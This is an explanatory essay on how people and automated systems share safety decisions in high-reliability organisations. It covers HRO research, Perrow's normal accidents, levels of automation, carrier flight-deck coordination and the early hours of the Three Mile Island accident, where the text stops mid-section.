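# People and machines in high-reliability organisations: how they share safety decisions

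## What high-reliability organisations are, and what it means to team people with machines

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) is one that operates hazardous, complex technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The usual examples are air traffic control, nuclear power stations, electricity grids and naval aircraft carriers. People in these organisations share their work with machines. For example, an instrument sounds an alarm, a computer proposes a course or a protective system shuts down a reactor, and a person confirms, corrects or stops the action. A shared safety decision is one that can prevent or cause an accident and in which both a person and a machine have a part.

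Two lines of research deal with these decisions. Organisation theorists ask why some hazardous organisations fail so rarely. Engineers and psychologists in the field of human factors study how people's work changes when a machine takes over part of it.

### The Berkeley studies

Research on HROs began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the work and that the psychologist Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The group had noticed that some organisations with very dangerous technology were performing far better than expected. Almost nothing had been published on organisations that must not fail even once because a single large error might destroy their whole industry. They chose to study the US air traffic control system, electricity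 grids and the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed many times with catastrophic results but had not. According to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022), Roberts's group used relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement or outages per hour of service. The label therefore describes an organisation's record of failures relative to its exposure to danger, and an HRO can still have accidents.

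Rochlin described the safety culture of these organisations as a shared belief that operations could go on safely, which people maintained by constantly preparing for the next surprise. The researchers had expected operators to think of safety as avoiding errors and incidents, but operators hardly spoke of it that way. The group also found overlapping jobs, constant cross-checks, and rewards for people who reported their own mistakes. Authority was "nested", meaning that routine operations followed a strict hierarchy, but decisions moved to whoever had the information and experience when demands rose. Roberts saw decision-makers resist new technology. The resulting mix of old and new equipment kept manual skills in practice and let some organisations keep working without electricity.

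Because the group chose its organisations for their success, its studies could not establish which habits caused it. La Porte conceded in 1996 that the characteristics might be necessary without being sufficient. One attempt to introduce them elsewhere partly supports his caution. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, retell the case of a children's intensive care unit that gave bedside nurses more training and more authority to decide. Mortality fell during the redesign, though a single unit cannot show that the redesign was the cause. The unit's leaders had to shield the new arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually returned to its old practices.

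### Five principles

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the field studies in 1999 into five habits of attention, which they called mindful organising.

*Preoccupation with failure* means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of a wider problem. If one relief valve sticks during a test, staff check every valve of that make, even if the stuck valve eventually opened. People with this habit distrust a run of good results, because success makes people less attentive.

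*Reluctance to simplify* means refusing to accept the first convenient explanation. A maintenance team that finds a tripped pump asks someone with a different background to look for other causes instead of settling on "operator error".

No one person can see all of a large operation, so *sensitivity to operations* has to be a joint effort. Controllers on a shift say aloud what they are changing, and a colleague at the next desk notices when two changes conflict.

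*Commitment to resilience* means preparing to contain errors as well as trying to prevent them. For example, a crew that practises running the plant with its main display switched off is preparing for a failure that nobody has predicted in detail.

*Deference to expertise* means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. If a pump starts shaking, for example, the shift manager lets the technician who looks after it decide whether it must stop.

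This last habit is harder to apply when one of the candidates is a machine. A computer may have more data on one variable than anyone in the room but none on the maintenance job that explains the odd reading.

### Perrow's opposing theory

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of good organisation would be enough to prevent accidents. He developed his theory, which has two variables, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*.

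Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. Two trivial faults, each with its own backup, can combine into a condition for which no procedure exists. A system is tightly coupled when one event quickly forces the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. Operators of a chemical reactor, for example, have to think while the reaction continues, whereas workers on an assembly line can stop the belt first.

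In Perrow's sense, a normal accident happens when complexity produces an unexpected interaction and tight coupling turns it into a cascade. Such accidents are "normal" because they are built into the system, however often they happen. In *Normal Accidents*, published in The Montreal Review, Perrow uses the term more narrowly than it is popularly used, reserving it for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he did not think they were inevitable.

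Perrow argued that complex systems need decentralised authority, because the people closest to the equipment meet surprises that headquarters could not have planned for, and they need freedom to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because an improvised step in one place has consequences elsewhere before anyone can check it. Everybody therefore has to follow a sequence worked out in advance. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of authority at the same time, and Perrow held that no organisation can provide this. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including existing nuclear plants.

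HRO researchers answered with the idea of nested authority, in which the same organisation can switch between centralised and decentralised control within minutes, as conditions require. This removes the contradiction only if people recognise in time which arrangement they need, and they may not when faults interact in a new way. Weick also weakened the contradiction by arguing, in a study of the collision of two airliners at Tenerife, that complexity and coupling change with the situation. Perrow himself allowed that better organisation and technical fixes had reduced both in air traffic control.

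### Sagan's test and the reply

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining how US nuclear forces operated during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The case seemed to favour the HRO researchers, because the forces were disciplined and had ample resources, and no weapon had gone off by accident. But Sagan found a series of close calls. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and that the two theories were incompatible.

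La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that the theories were compatible. They accepted that normal accidents happen and that the conditions Perrow described are real. But they argued that those conditions should produce more such accidents than actually occur, and that HRO research explains why there are fewer. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the dispute very hard to settle with evidence, because Perrow can attribute a near miss to luck and La Porte can attribute it to the organisation. Haavik and colleagues say the debate faded out in deadlock, though they value Sagan's history whether or not one accepts his reading of it.

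The disagreement is most practical over redundancy, which means having a second person, device or channel that can do or check the same task if the first fails. HRO researchers listed redundancy among the defences they had observed. Perrow thought extra safeguards add complexity and so create new ways for accidents to happen. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Haavik and colleagues report an explanation by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who think Perrow's warning concerned complex, tightly coupled systems, while the HRO examples of protective redundancy came from loosely coupled ones.

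### A worked example of redundancy

When the second check on a machine is a person, the benefit depends on how far the person judges independently. Suppose that a machine and a person each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the person simply follows the machine, and in the other half judges alone as before. In the half where the person follows, every miss by the machine is a miss by both:

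0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

In the half where the person judges alone, both miss as rarely as in the independent case:

0.5 × (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.005.

The sum is 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 hazards, 55 now get past both checks instead of 10.

The share of cases that both the machine and the person miss is *m* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *h*], where *m* is the machine's miss rate, *h* is the person's miss rate when judging alone, and *f* is the share of cases in which the person follows the machine. If *m* and *h* are both 10%, and the person follows the machine in one case in ten, both miss 1.9% of cases, almost double the 1% expected if they judged independently. If the person always follows the machine, both miss 10%, the same as the machine alone.

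The person's own miss rate stays at 10% throughout, because following the machine and judging alone are equally accurate here. An organisation that tested the machine and the person separately would therefore find no decline in either. It would find the loss only by comparing which hazards each one misses.

This loss comes from what human-factors researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag. The calculation assumes that the person follows the machine in a random half of cases. If people defer more often when the machine is wrong, perhaps because those cases confuse everyone, the joint figure is worse. Two checks can also fail together without any deference, for instance when the machine and the person rely on the same faulty sensor.

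### Sociotechnical systems

In that example, the pair's safety depends on the relation between its members. Sociotechnical theory is the study of such relations. A sociotechnical system is the people, tasks, structure and technology of a workplace considered as a whole, and its safety depends on how these parts fit together.

The idea grew out of a 1951 study of British coal mines by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London. Miners had traditionally worked a short stretch of coal in small groups, doing every task themselves and setting their own pace. The mechanised longwall method put many more men on a long face and divided the work among three shifts. The first cut the coal, the second moved the conveyor and extended the tunnels, and the third loaded the coal. A shift that fell behind left problems for the next, and no group was responsible for the whole cycle.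 Trist and Bamforth attributed the poor output and the strain among the men to this way of organising work around the machinery. Their successors concluded that designers should develop the technical and social sides together, and that no single design is best for all workplaces.

This early theory treats people and technology as two separate things that need to be aligned. Later safety researchers, including Torgeir Haavik, Jean-Christophe Le Coze and Stian Antonsen, take a relational view, which Antonsen has since applied to learning algorithms. For Haavik, people and equipment get their safety-relevant properties from their relations to one another. Le Coze doubts that anyone trying to understand a high-risk system can separate its technology from the rest. For example, an office clerk's password habits have no bearing on safety until the clerk's computer shares a network with the controls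 of a plant. The boundary of the system is also uncertain on this view, since software developers and data suppliers who never visit the plant may belong inside it.

If everything gets its properties from everything else, as the relational view holds, an investigator has no obvious place to stop. The view is still useful as a warning against certifying a machine and an operator separately and then calling the combination safe.

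### Resilience engineering

Since the early 2000s, a second group of researchers, including Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, has developed resilience engineering. It studies how people adapt in ordinary work, especially the gap between work as imagined (the job as procedures and software describe it) and work as done (the job as people do it).

Haavik and colleagues compare resilience engineering with HRO research through a disagreement over Weick's description of reliability as a "dynamic non-event", in which people adjust constantly and the result is that nothing happens. Hollnagel objected that nobody can count non-events and proposed calling safety a dynamic event, in which work goes well. He pointed out that if one operation in 10,000 fails, people can also learn from the other 9,999. The two fields differ in method as well as wording. HRO researchers look for what sets exceptionally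 safe organisations apart and recommend it to others. Resilience engineers hold that success and failure come from the same everyday variation, and they are more hesitant to prescribe practices.

The two schools also differ on variation. Operators in many HROs keep the system within states they know and have analysed, and they follow procedures strictly. Resilience engineers often want more variety in how people respond, to match the variety of what can go wrong. A designer deciding how far an operator may depart from a machine's instruction will therefore get different answers from the two schools.

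Haavik and colleagues advise against merging HRO research, which they summarise as the study of how organisations work, with resilience engineering, which they summarise as the study of how work works. They also think it is difficult to learn from success alone, because an observer needs some idea of what can go wrong to recognise what is going right. Just before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, senior managers were on the drilling rig to celebrate its record on occupational accidents, which was good but concerned a different hazard.

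### Levels of automation

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems depend on and adjust to each other to do a joint task. The older approach divided the task between them. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up lists of what people do better and what machines do better, so that designers could assign each function to one or the other. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the two lists with a scale of ten levels of automation.

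| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
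| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program selects this |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal for safety because an operator who does nothing, whether busy, confused or absent, stops the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. A collision warning in a car automates the first two stages almost completely and leaves the braking to the driver.

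Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this scale, a single line from human control to full automation, makes designers believe that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and argues that many systems can be high on both. A surgical robot automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control than bare hands would. Some functions, such as airbag deployment, have to happen too fast for human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor, did not appear in the user manual, and could act against pilots who had not been trained to override it.

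*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in *Ergonomics*, also objects that the scale covers one person, one machine and one narrow task, while real operations involve many of each. It cites a study of military transport scheduling in which the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances and the commander's priorities kept changing. When planners could adjust the machine's parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range of plans than they might have found alone. The article also questions the value of a veto. Grandmasters of chess and Go have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's surprising move was brilliant or a mistake. An operator in that position has no basis for deciding whether to use the veto.

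### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what automation leaves for people to do. She considered a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and with little support for doing them. The operator also has to monitor the automation, and people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods.

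Operators who only watch a process also lose skill at controlling it, because that skill needs practice. Yet the automation hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the task demands more skill than normal. The operator must also work out what has been happening before they can act. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have been supervising automation and no longer know the situation well enough to take over. Better automation makes the problem worse in one respect, because people get less practice in handling failures when failures are rarer.

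Later experiments support Bainbridge's main point. People who supervise automation have trouble detecting that it has failed and then understanding the failure, so they intervene badly. *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, reviewed some thirty years of such research and concluded that these difficulties would probably continue with more capable AI.

### What makes a machine a team player

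If monitoring is a poor job for people, the alternative is to design the machine to work with them more like a good colleague. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) began with what people need from each other when they act together. The first need is what they call the Basic Compact, an agreement, often tacit, to pursue the joint goal and to give notice before dropping out. Drivers have such an agreement with each other, and someone rushing a passenger to hospital turns on the hazard lights to show that they are no longer fully keeping to it.

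The partners must also be predictable, since nobody can plan around a colleague whose actions they can't anticipate. They must be directable, so that each can redirect the other when priorities change. And they need common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand short messages. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure he had seen it, because the display could not show who had noticed what.

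Machines fall short on each count, as the paper's example from aviation shows. Ice builds up on one wing and reduces its lift. The autopilot keeps correcting for the imbalance as the ice thickens, without alerting the crew. When it can correct no further, the pilots take over late, with an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human co-pilot would have said much earlier that the controls felt wrong.

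Klein and colleagues doubt that an alarm set at a fixed threshold works well, because it usually sounds either too early, so crews learn to ignore it, or too late to help. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, ask for a continuous view of what the machine is doing and will do next, which they call observability, and an easy way to redirect it, which they call directability.

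Predictability may be the hardest requirement for learning systems. Klein and colleagues noted in 2004 that a machine that adapts to its user becomes less predictable to that user, who then hesitates to adapt in return. They thought no automation of the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that future machines might join a team as a small child or a novice does. Machines have since become fluent in ordinary language, which makes signalling easier but does not make their next action easier to predict.

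### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Shneiderman rejects the language of teaming. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," he writes. He argues that designers who try to build a teammate tend to imitate a person and neglect what computers do best, such as fast calculation, precise sensors and dense displays. Users may expect more understanding than the machine has. Calling a machine a teammate also blurs responsibility, which he wants to keep with people. In later work he proposed terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". Klein, Paul Feltovich and Woods, who helped write the requirements for machine team players, raised some similar concerns in 2005.

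The National Academies committee accepted that the arguments had merit but kept the word. It defined a team by the interdependence of its members. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but these are tools because neither has a role of its own that must fit with the soldier's. A search dog or a drone does have such a role, though no one expects it to search as a human would. The committee added that more capable machines need more coordination with people, and that thinking of them as part of a team helps designers focus on that need. It said that teammates need not be equal in ability, responsibility or authority, and that the human should generally have authority over the AI system.

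Shneiderman also wants people in control, so the disagreement is mainly about how each word affects what designers and users do. Calling a machine a tool protects human responsibility better, while calling it a teammate draws attention to the coordination failures in the icing example, which a designer of tools could overlook. Operators also need the means to intervene, which neither word provides. The committee therefore turned to a NATO working group's account of meaningful human control, meaning that people have the authority, information, skill and time to prevent an accident. The working group asked that the person be free to choose and able to change what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict the system's behaviour.

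There is little evidence on which designs meet these conditions in real operations. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, note that a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found mostly laboratory experiments, with limited real-world application.

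## The aircraft carrier flight deck

The Berkeley researchers thought that flight operations on US Navy carriers came closer to the limits of safe operation than anything else they studied. Air traffic controllers have a wide margin for error because they keep aircraft about five miles apart, while a carrier crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuelled aircraft and live weapons. One senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, half the usual time between planes, and a crew of 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aeroplane close up.

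### A crew that keeps changing

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described what they saw aboard two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. They followed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, and talked to sailors of all ranks. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier, the *Theodore Roosevelt*. The article appeared in a naval journal, and the three researchers called their conclusions preliminary.

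The carriers lacked the long experience and stable teams that air traffic control and electricity grids relied on. Almost the whole crew changed about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Newcomers arrived even in the middle of a deployment, because tours of duty did not follow the ship's sailing schedule. About every eighteen months, the crew had to rebuild the ship's routines in a long training period called a workup, practising first with single aircraft and then with more and more.

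Crews retained their knowledge despite turnover because chief petty officers with long service in one speciality moved between similar ships. Many officers had also served on another carrier, and people left a few at a time, so someone was usually aboard to teach newcomers. Nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues credited the turnover with part of the carriers' success, because new officers questioned routines that a settled staff might have stopped thinking about. That is plausible, but they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

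The researchers had stronger evidence that practice matters. On one ship, the Navy cut two weeks from the workup to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. The crew succeeded, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher.

Much of what the crew knew was not in any manual. The manuals described single tasks in detail and warned against actions that had caused accidents, but they said little about how the tasks fitted together. This caused trouble for ZOG, a computer system that the Navy tried to introduce on the *Carl Vinson*. ZOG could work as intended only if someone entered nearly everything about how the ship ran, and probably no single person in the Navy knew all of it.

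Crews still wrote radar data down with grease pencils and kept mechanical indicators for the landing gear on deck. They changed a method only after a unit had shown at sea that another worked better. A badly placed device could do harm. On one new carrier, the scale model that handlers used to plan the deck stood at right angles to the deck and blocked the responsible officer's view from his only window, and the first crew could not arrange its aircraft effectively.

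### How a landing is coordinated

Returning aircraft wait in a holding pattern until the carrier is ready for them. A landing aircraft catches a steel wire with a hook under its tail, and an arresting-gear engine below deck brakes the wire to stop the aircraft. The right engine setting depends on the aircraft's weight and speed. If the crew sets the engine for too heavy an aircraft, the wire can pull the hook out, and if they set it for too light an aircraft, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea.

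Before each landing the crew therefore identifies the aircraft, and four teams in separate compartments each set one engine by hand. People in the control tower repeat the settings aloud, as do people on the platform of the landing signal officer, a pilot who watches each approach from beside the landing area. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. The talk sounds like chatter to an outsider, but experienced listeners know how the sequence should go and react almost at once when something does not fit.

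The landing signal officer watches each aircraft approach and can wave it off, ordering the pilot to climb away and try again. The pilot must obey. Any sailor on deck, even the lowest-ranking, may suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so on seeing a serious danger. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often praise one in public for being right. The rule makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually wastes time and fuel, whereas a danger on deck may develop faster than a message can travel up the chain of command.

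The four teams work separately, so a slip by one affects only one wire, but they all depend on the same information about which aircraft is coming in. Rochlin and colleagues noted that a wrong setting on all four engines could arise only in the tower, and that the tower had further independent checks for this reason. A ship has no room for a spare department for every task, so much of the backup came from people who knew several jobs besides their own. The researchers saw a number of them "just watching" colleagues work, even in calm periods.

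By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million engine settings, and no wrong setting was recorded as having caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven such serious errors in twenty years, which Rochlin and colleagues put at roughly one in a million settings. Nobody documented the errors that the crew caught in time, so we cannot tell how many each check stopped, or whether six listeners would have done as well as twelve.

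### Three modes of authority

The same people on a carrier move between three modes of nested authority, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini. In the routine mode, they follow the hierarchy. In the high-tempo mode, a junior specialist can direct a superior. In the emergency mode, each person takes an assigned part in a response they have worked out in advance.

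Informal authority also extended to planning. Rochlin and colleagues watched officers settle the next day's flights mostly by argument, in person and by telephone. Each officer resisted demands that would have endangered his own unit. A superior gave a direct order only when the officers deadlocked, which was rare. The rank system still helped, because officers who were promoted under stable rules and stood to gain from good joint results had little reason to hoard information.

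The familiar advice to defer to expertise has limits in the emergency mode. Deference works when someone present understands the problem and the others have time to find out who it is. In a fire among armed aircraft, there may be no such person and no time to look for one, so the crew follows a fixed sequence, much as Perrow thought tightly coupled systems required. Switching modes is also easier on a carrier, where everyone knows when flight operations begin and hears the alarm in an emergency, than in an organisation where trouble builds up slowly without a clear signal.

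### Collective mind

If nobody on a carrier knows every task, the crew's reliability must depend on how its members coordinate their work. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, called this coordination a collective mind. They meant that people act with care for how their actions connect, which they called heedful interrelating. They did not mean that a crew has a mind separate from those of its members.

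Heedful interrelating has three parts, which the work of an arresting-gear operator illustrates. The operator contributes by setting the engine. He represents the wider system to himself by keeping in mind that a pilot is approaching and that others are waiting to hear the setting. He subordinates his own task to that system by reporting when the others need the report, even if another moment would suit him better. An operator who sets the engine correctly and then stops listening has done his own job, but he will miss a late change of aircraft.

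Crew members therefore need to know what neighbouring jobs require from their own, what their colleagues expect to hear, and what a departure from the routine would sound like. They do not need to be able to do every job, but familiarity with other roles makes the group harder to break up. Weick, in his study of the Mann Gulch forest fire, argued that people who keep all the group's roles in mind can take over a role when someone drops out. He added that in his research with Roberts on carrier accidents, the people who avoided accidents made sure they had a way out of a situation before they got into it.

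### Rules of thumb against an optimising planner

A planning program also needs a representation of the deck, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how good that representation had to be. When they began, handlers still tracked the traffic by moving miniature aircraft on a scale model, according to AVweb's *MIT Helps Update Aircraft Carrier Technology* (2011). The MIT prototype used sensor tags to show aircraft and crew on a digital map, and it proposed schedules that a person could accept or change. In *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System for Aircraft Carrier Deck Scheduling* (2011), Ryan, Cummings and colleagues expected that uncrewed aircraft, a faster pace and smaller crews would make such automation necessary.

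The main experiment came two years later, in Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues' *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (2013). The researchers first had to find out how handlers replan when something breaks, since the Navy neither taught this formally nor measured it. They put example problems to more than two dozen experienced naval personnel, drew up nine rules of thumb from the answers, and checked the rules by working through further problems in front of the same people. The rules include changing the schedule as little as possible, spreading work evenly across the deck, keeping as much equipment available as possible, and halting operations if anyone is in immediate danger.

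The competing planner chose start times for every task of every aircraft so as to make this sum as small as possible:

sum of *p* × (*s* + *t*),

where *p* is the aircraft's priority from 1 to 5, *s* is the time at which the task starts and *t* is its expected duration. Suppose two aircraft each need two minutes on the same catapult, one with priority 5 and the other with priority 3. Launching the urgent one first gives 5 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 22, and the reverse order gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26, so the planner sends the urgent one first. The planner also had to respect fixed limits. It could not, for example, start launches from two neighbouring catapults at the same moment, and it had to land a leaking aircraft before a set deadline. It stopped searching after about half a second, and its schedules were still within about 2% of the best possible.

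In the first of three simulated scenarios, twenty aircraft were waiting to launch when one of the three usable catapults failed. In the second, twenty aircraft were coming in to land when one developed a fuel leak and another a hydraulic fault. In the third, eighteen aircraft were coming in to land, one of them developed a fuel leak, and a sudden order came to launch two more. Ryan and colleagues ran each scenario thirty times with the handlers' rules, thirty times with the planner and thirty times with no replanning. The same operator used both the rules and the planner, so the experiment compared the two methods and did not test working handlers.

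| Scenario | Time with the rules | Time with the planner | How far the leaking aircraft moved up the landing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catapult failure | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not applicable |
| Two faults during landing | 55.5 minutes | 54.4 minutes | Rules: 11 places; planner: 1 place |
| Landings, extra launches and a leak | 45.9 minutes | 47.2 minutes | Rules: to the front; planner: 1 place |

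Across all three scenarios, the handlers' rules did better on 11 of 17 measures, the planner on three, and the two tied on the other three. Most of the differences were small. After the catapult failure, for example, both methods divided the aircraft evenly between the two remaining catapults, but the planner's schedule kept the crew busy about a minute longer per person. The planner had used average arrival times for crew members, whereas the handlers' rules came from years of watching people cross the deck.

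In the third scenario the planner lost time because it changed the landing position of almost every aircraft. Its model did not include the small delay that each change caused in the simulation. The rule against unnecessary changes avoided most of these delays, although it was not devised for this simulation. The rule probably also helps listeners on a deck catch errors, which the experiment did not measure. They catch errors by noticing departures from the routine, and this would be much harder after a computer had rearranged the whole landing order.

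The planner clearly succeeded only in the second scenario, where it gave up some safety margin to save a minute and shorten the total time that aircraft spent waiting to land. Under the rules, the aircraft with the fuel leak landed as early as possible. The aircraft with the hydraulic fault went towards the back, because a bad landing could have closed the deck to everyone behind it. The planner required the leaking aircraft to land by its deadline, and any extra margin counted only through the priority weight.

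Ryan and colleagues saw no major loss of safety from this and suggested that handlers may have more flexibility than they assume. Thirty simulation runs are too few to establish that. An accident with a 10% chance of happening in each run would be absent from all thirty about 4% of the time, and carriers aim for accident rates far below 10%. The Navy also had no data for validating the simulation, though naval staff who reviewed it thought it realistic.

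The MIT system left the decision with the handler, so it corresponded roughly to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Ryan gave MIT News an example of what the person could add. A handler who knows that a pilot tends to make shaky landings may bring that pilot in early, to leave time for a second attempt. *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations* (Michini and How, 2011) describes a different MIT planner that could pick up some of this experience from examples. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's recorded choices what the expert is trying to achieve, and its schedules resembled the experts' own. But a program that learns by imitation will also copy any caution that is no longer necessary, and it learns little about situations that the experts never demonstrated.

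### Uncrewed aircraft and automated landing

Landing has become more automated since 1987. Flight-control software in the Navy's Super Hornet jets now reduces the number of corrections a pilot must make on the final approach. In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet built by Northrop Grumman, landed on the carrier *George H.W. Bush* without a pilot at the controls.

Moving around the deck is a different problem, because an aircraft there has to move among people on foot. In December 2021 the Navy and Boeing tested a prototype of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, on the same ship. Deck directors gave their usual hand signals, and an operator with a handheld controller turned them into commands for the aircraft. This puts an extra person between the director and the aircraft, but everyone nearby can still see what the director wants the aircraft to do.

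Ryan and colleagues envisaged a more direct arrangement, in which an uncrewed aircraft receives an order such as "taxi to this catapult and takeoff" and a central computer replans for all aircraft at once. Such a system could respond faster than a chain of people. But its commands would travel by data link, so sailors could no longer overhear a wrong setting, as they can today. A navy that adopted it would need another way for bystanders to follow the computer's plans, and a way for any of them to stop the aircraft.

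### How far the 1987 findings carry over

The Berkeley group chose organisations for their success, so luck may explain part of what it found. If 100 identical organisations each had a 2% chance of a disaster every year, about 67 of them would have had none after twenty years. A researcher who visited only those 67 would find many shared habits, but the habits would not explain why these organisations had avoided disaster, because the other 33 would have the same ones.

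The arresting-gear figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. At the fleet's estimated rate of one serious error per million settings, a ship that had made a million settings would have a 37% chance of having made no serious errors. The *Enterprise* may therefore have been no better than the average US carrier. The fleet's low error rate is still impressive, but the ships shared most of their training and procedures, so comparing them could not show which practices produced it.

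The closest thing to a comparison is between different tasks on the same ship. The *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego during the research, and Rochlin and colleagues thought a difficult exercise combining two normally separate ones might have been partly to blame. Navigation on the bridge was more formal than work on the flight deck, and Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from a rule like the flight deck's, allowing anyone to call a halt. One grounding cannot prove her right, but it shows that a ship can be highly reliable at one task and fail at another. *Organizing for Reliability* also points out that the group had studied parts of larger organisations. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's jobs, alongside navigation, weapons handling and housing some six thousand people.

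The same book warns that a successful organisation may keep practices that no longer do anything, and gives the example of a gun drill. An inspecting officer asked about one step in the drill, and nobody could explain it until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the man was holding the horses, which were long gone. A hospital or power company that copied all of a carrier's habits might also copy a few that no longer serve a purpose.

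Copying the formal rules may not be enough either. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that the sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. They served in the same navy as the sailors whom Rochlin and colleagues had seen stop flight operations without fear of punishment.

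## The nuclear control room after Three Mile Island

In a nuclear power station, machines make the fastest safety decisions, whereas on a carrier deck people do most of the checking and any sailor can call a halt. A reactor shuts itself down within seconds of a serious fault, and the operators may then have to decide whether to let other automatic systems keep running. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut back an emergency cooling system that would have protected the reactor.

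### The first hours

In the plant's second unit, high-pressure water carried heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later, the pressure in the reactor system rose, and the relief valve opened as intended. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay was producing about 6% of the earlier heat, so the core still needed cooling.

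The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and water began to drain out of the reactor system. A light in the control room indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

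Two minutes into the accident, two high-pressure injection pumps started automatically because pressure was falling, and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the controls, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Within about a minute, water in the reactor began to boil. The crew then started draining more water because they still thought the system was too full.

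The leak lasted two hours and 22 minutes, until the crew closed a backup valve beneath the relief valve. By then the top of the core had been out of the water for some time, and almost another hour passed before anyone restored the full flow of emergency water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the reactor system and the buildings around it. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived undamaged if the operators had left the pumps running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

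### Were the operators wrong?

Frederick cut the flow because the water level in the pressuriser was rising fast and he thought the pumps were overfilling the system. Instructors had taught operators never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because this would make the pressure hard to control and might damage equipment.

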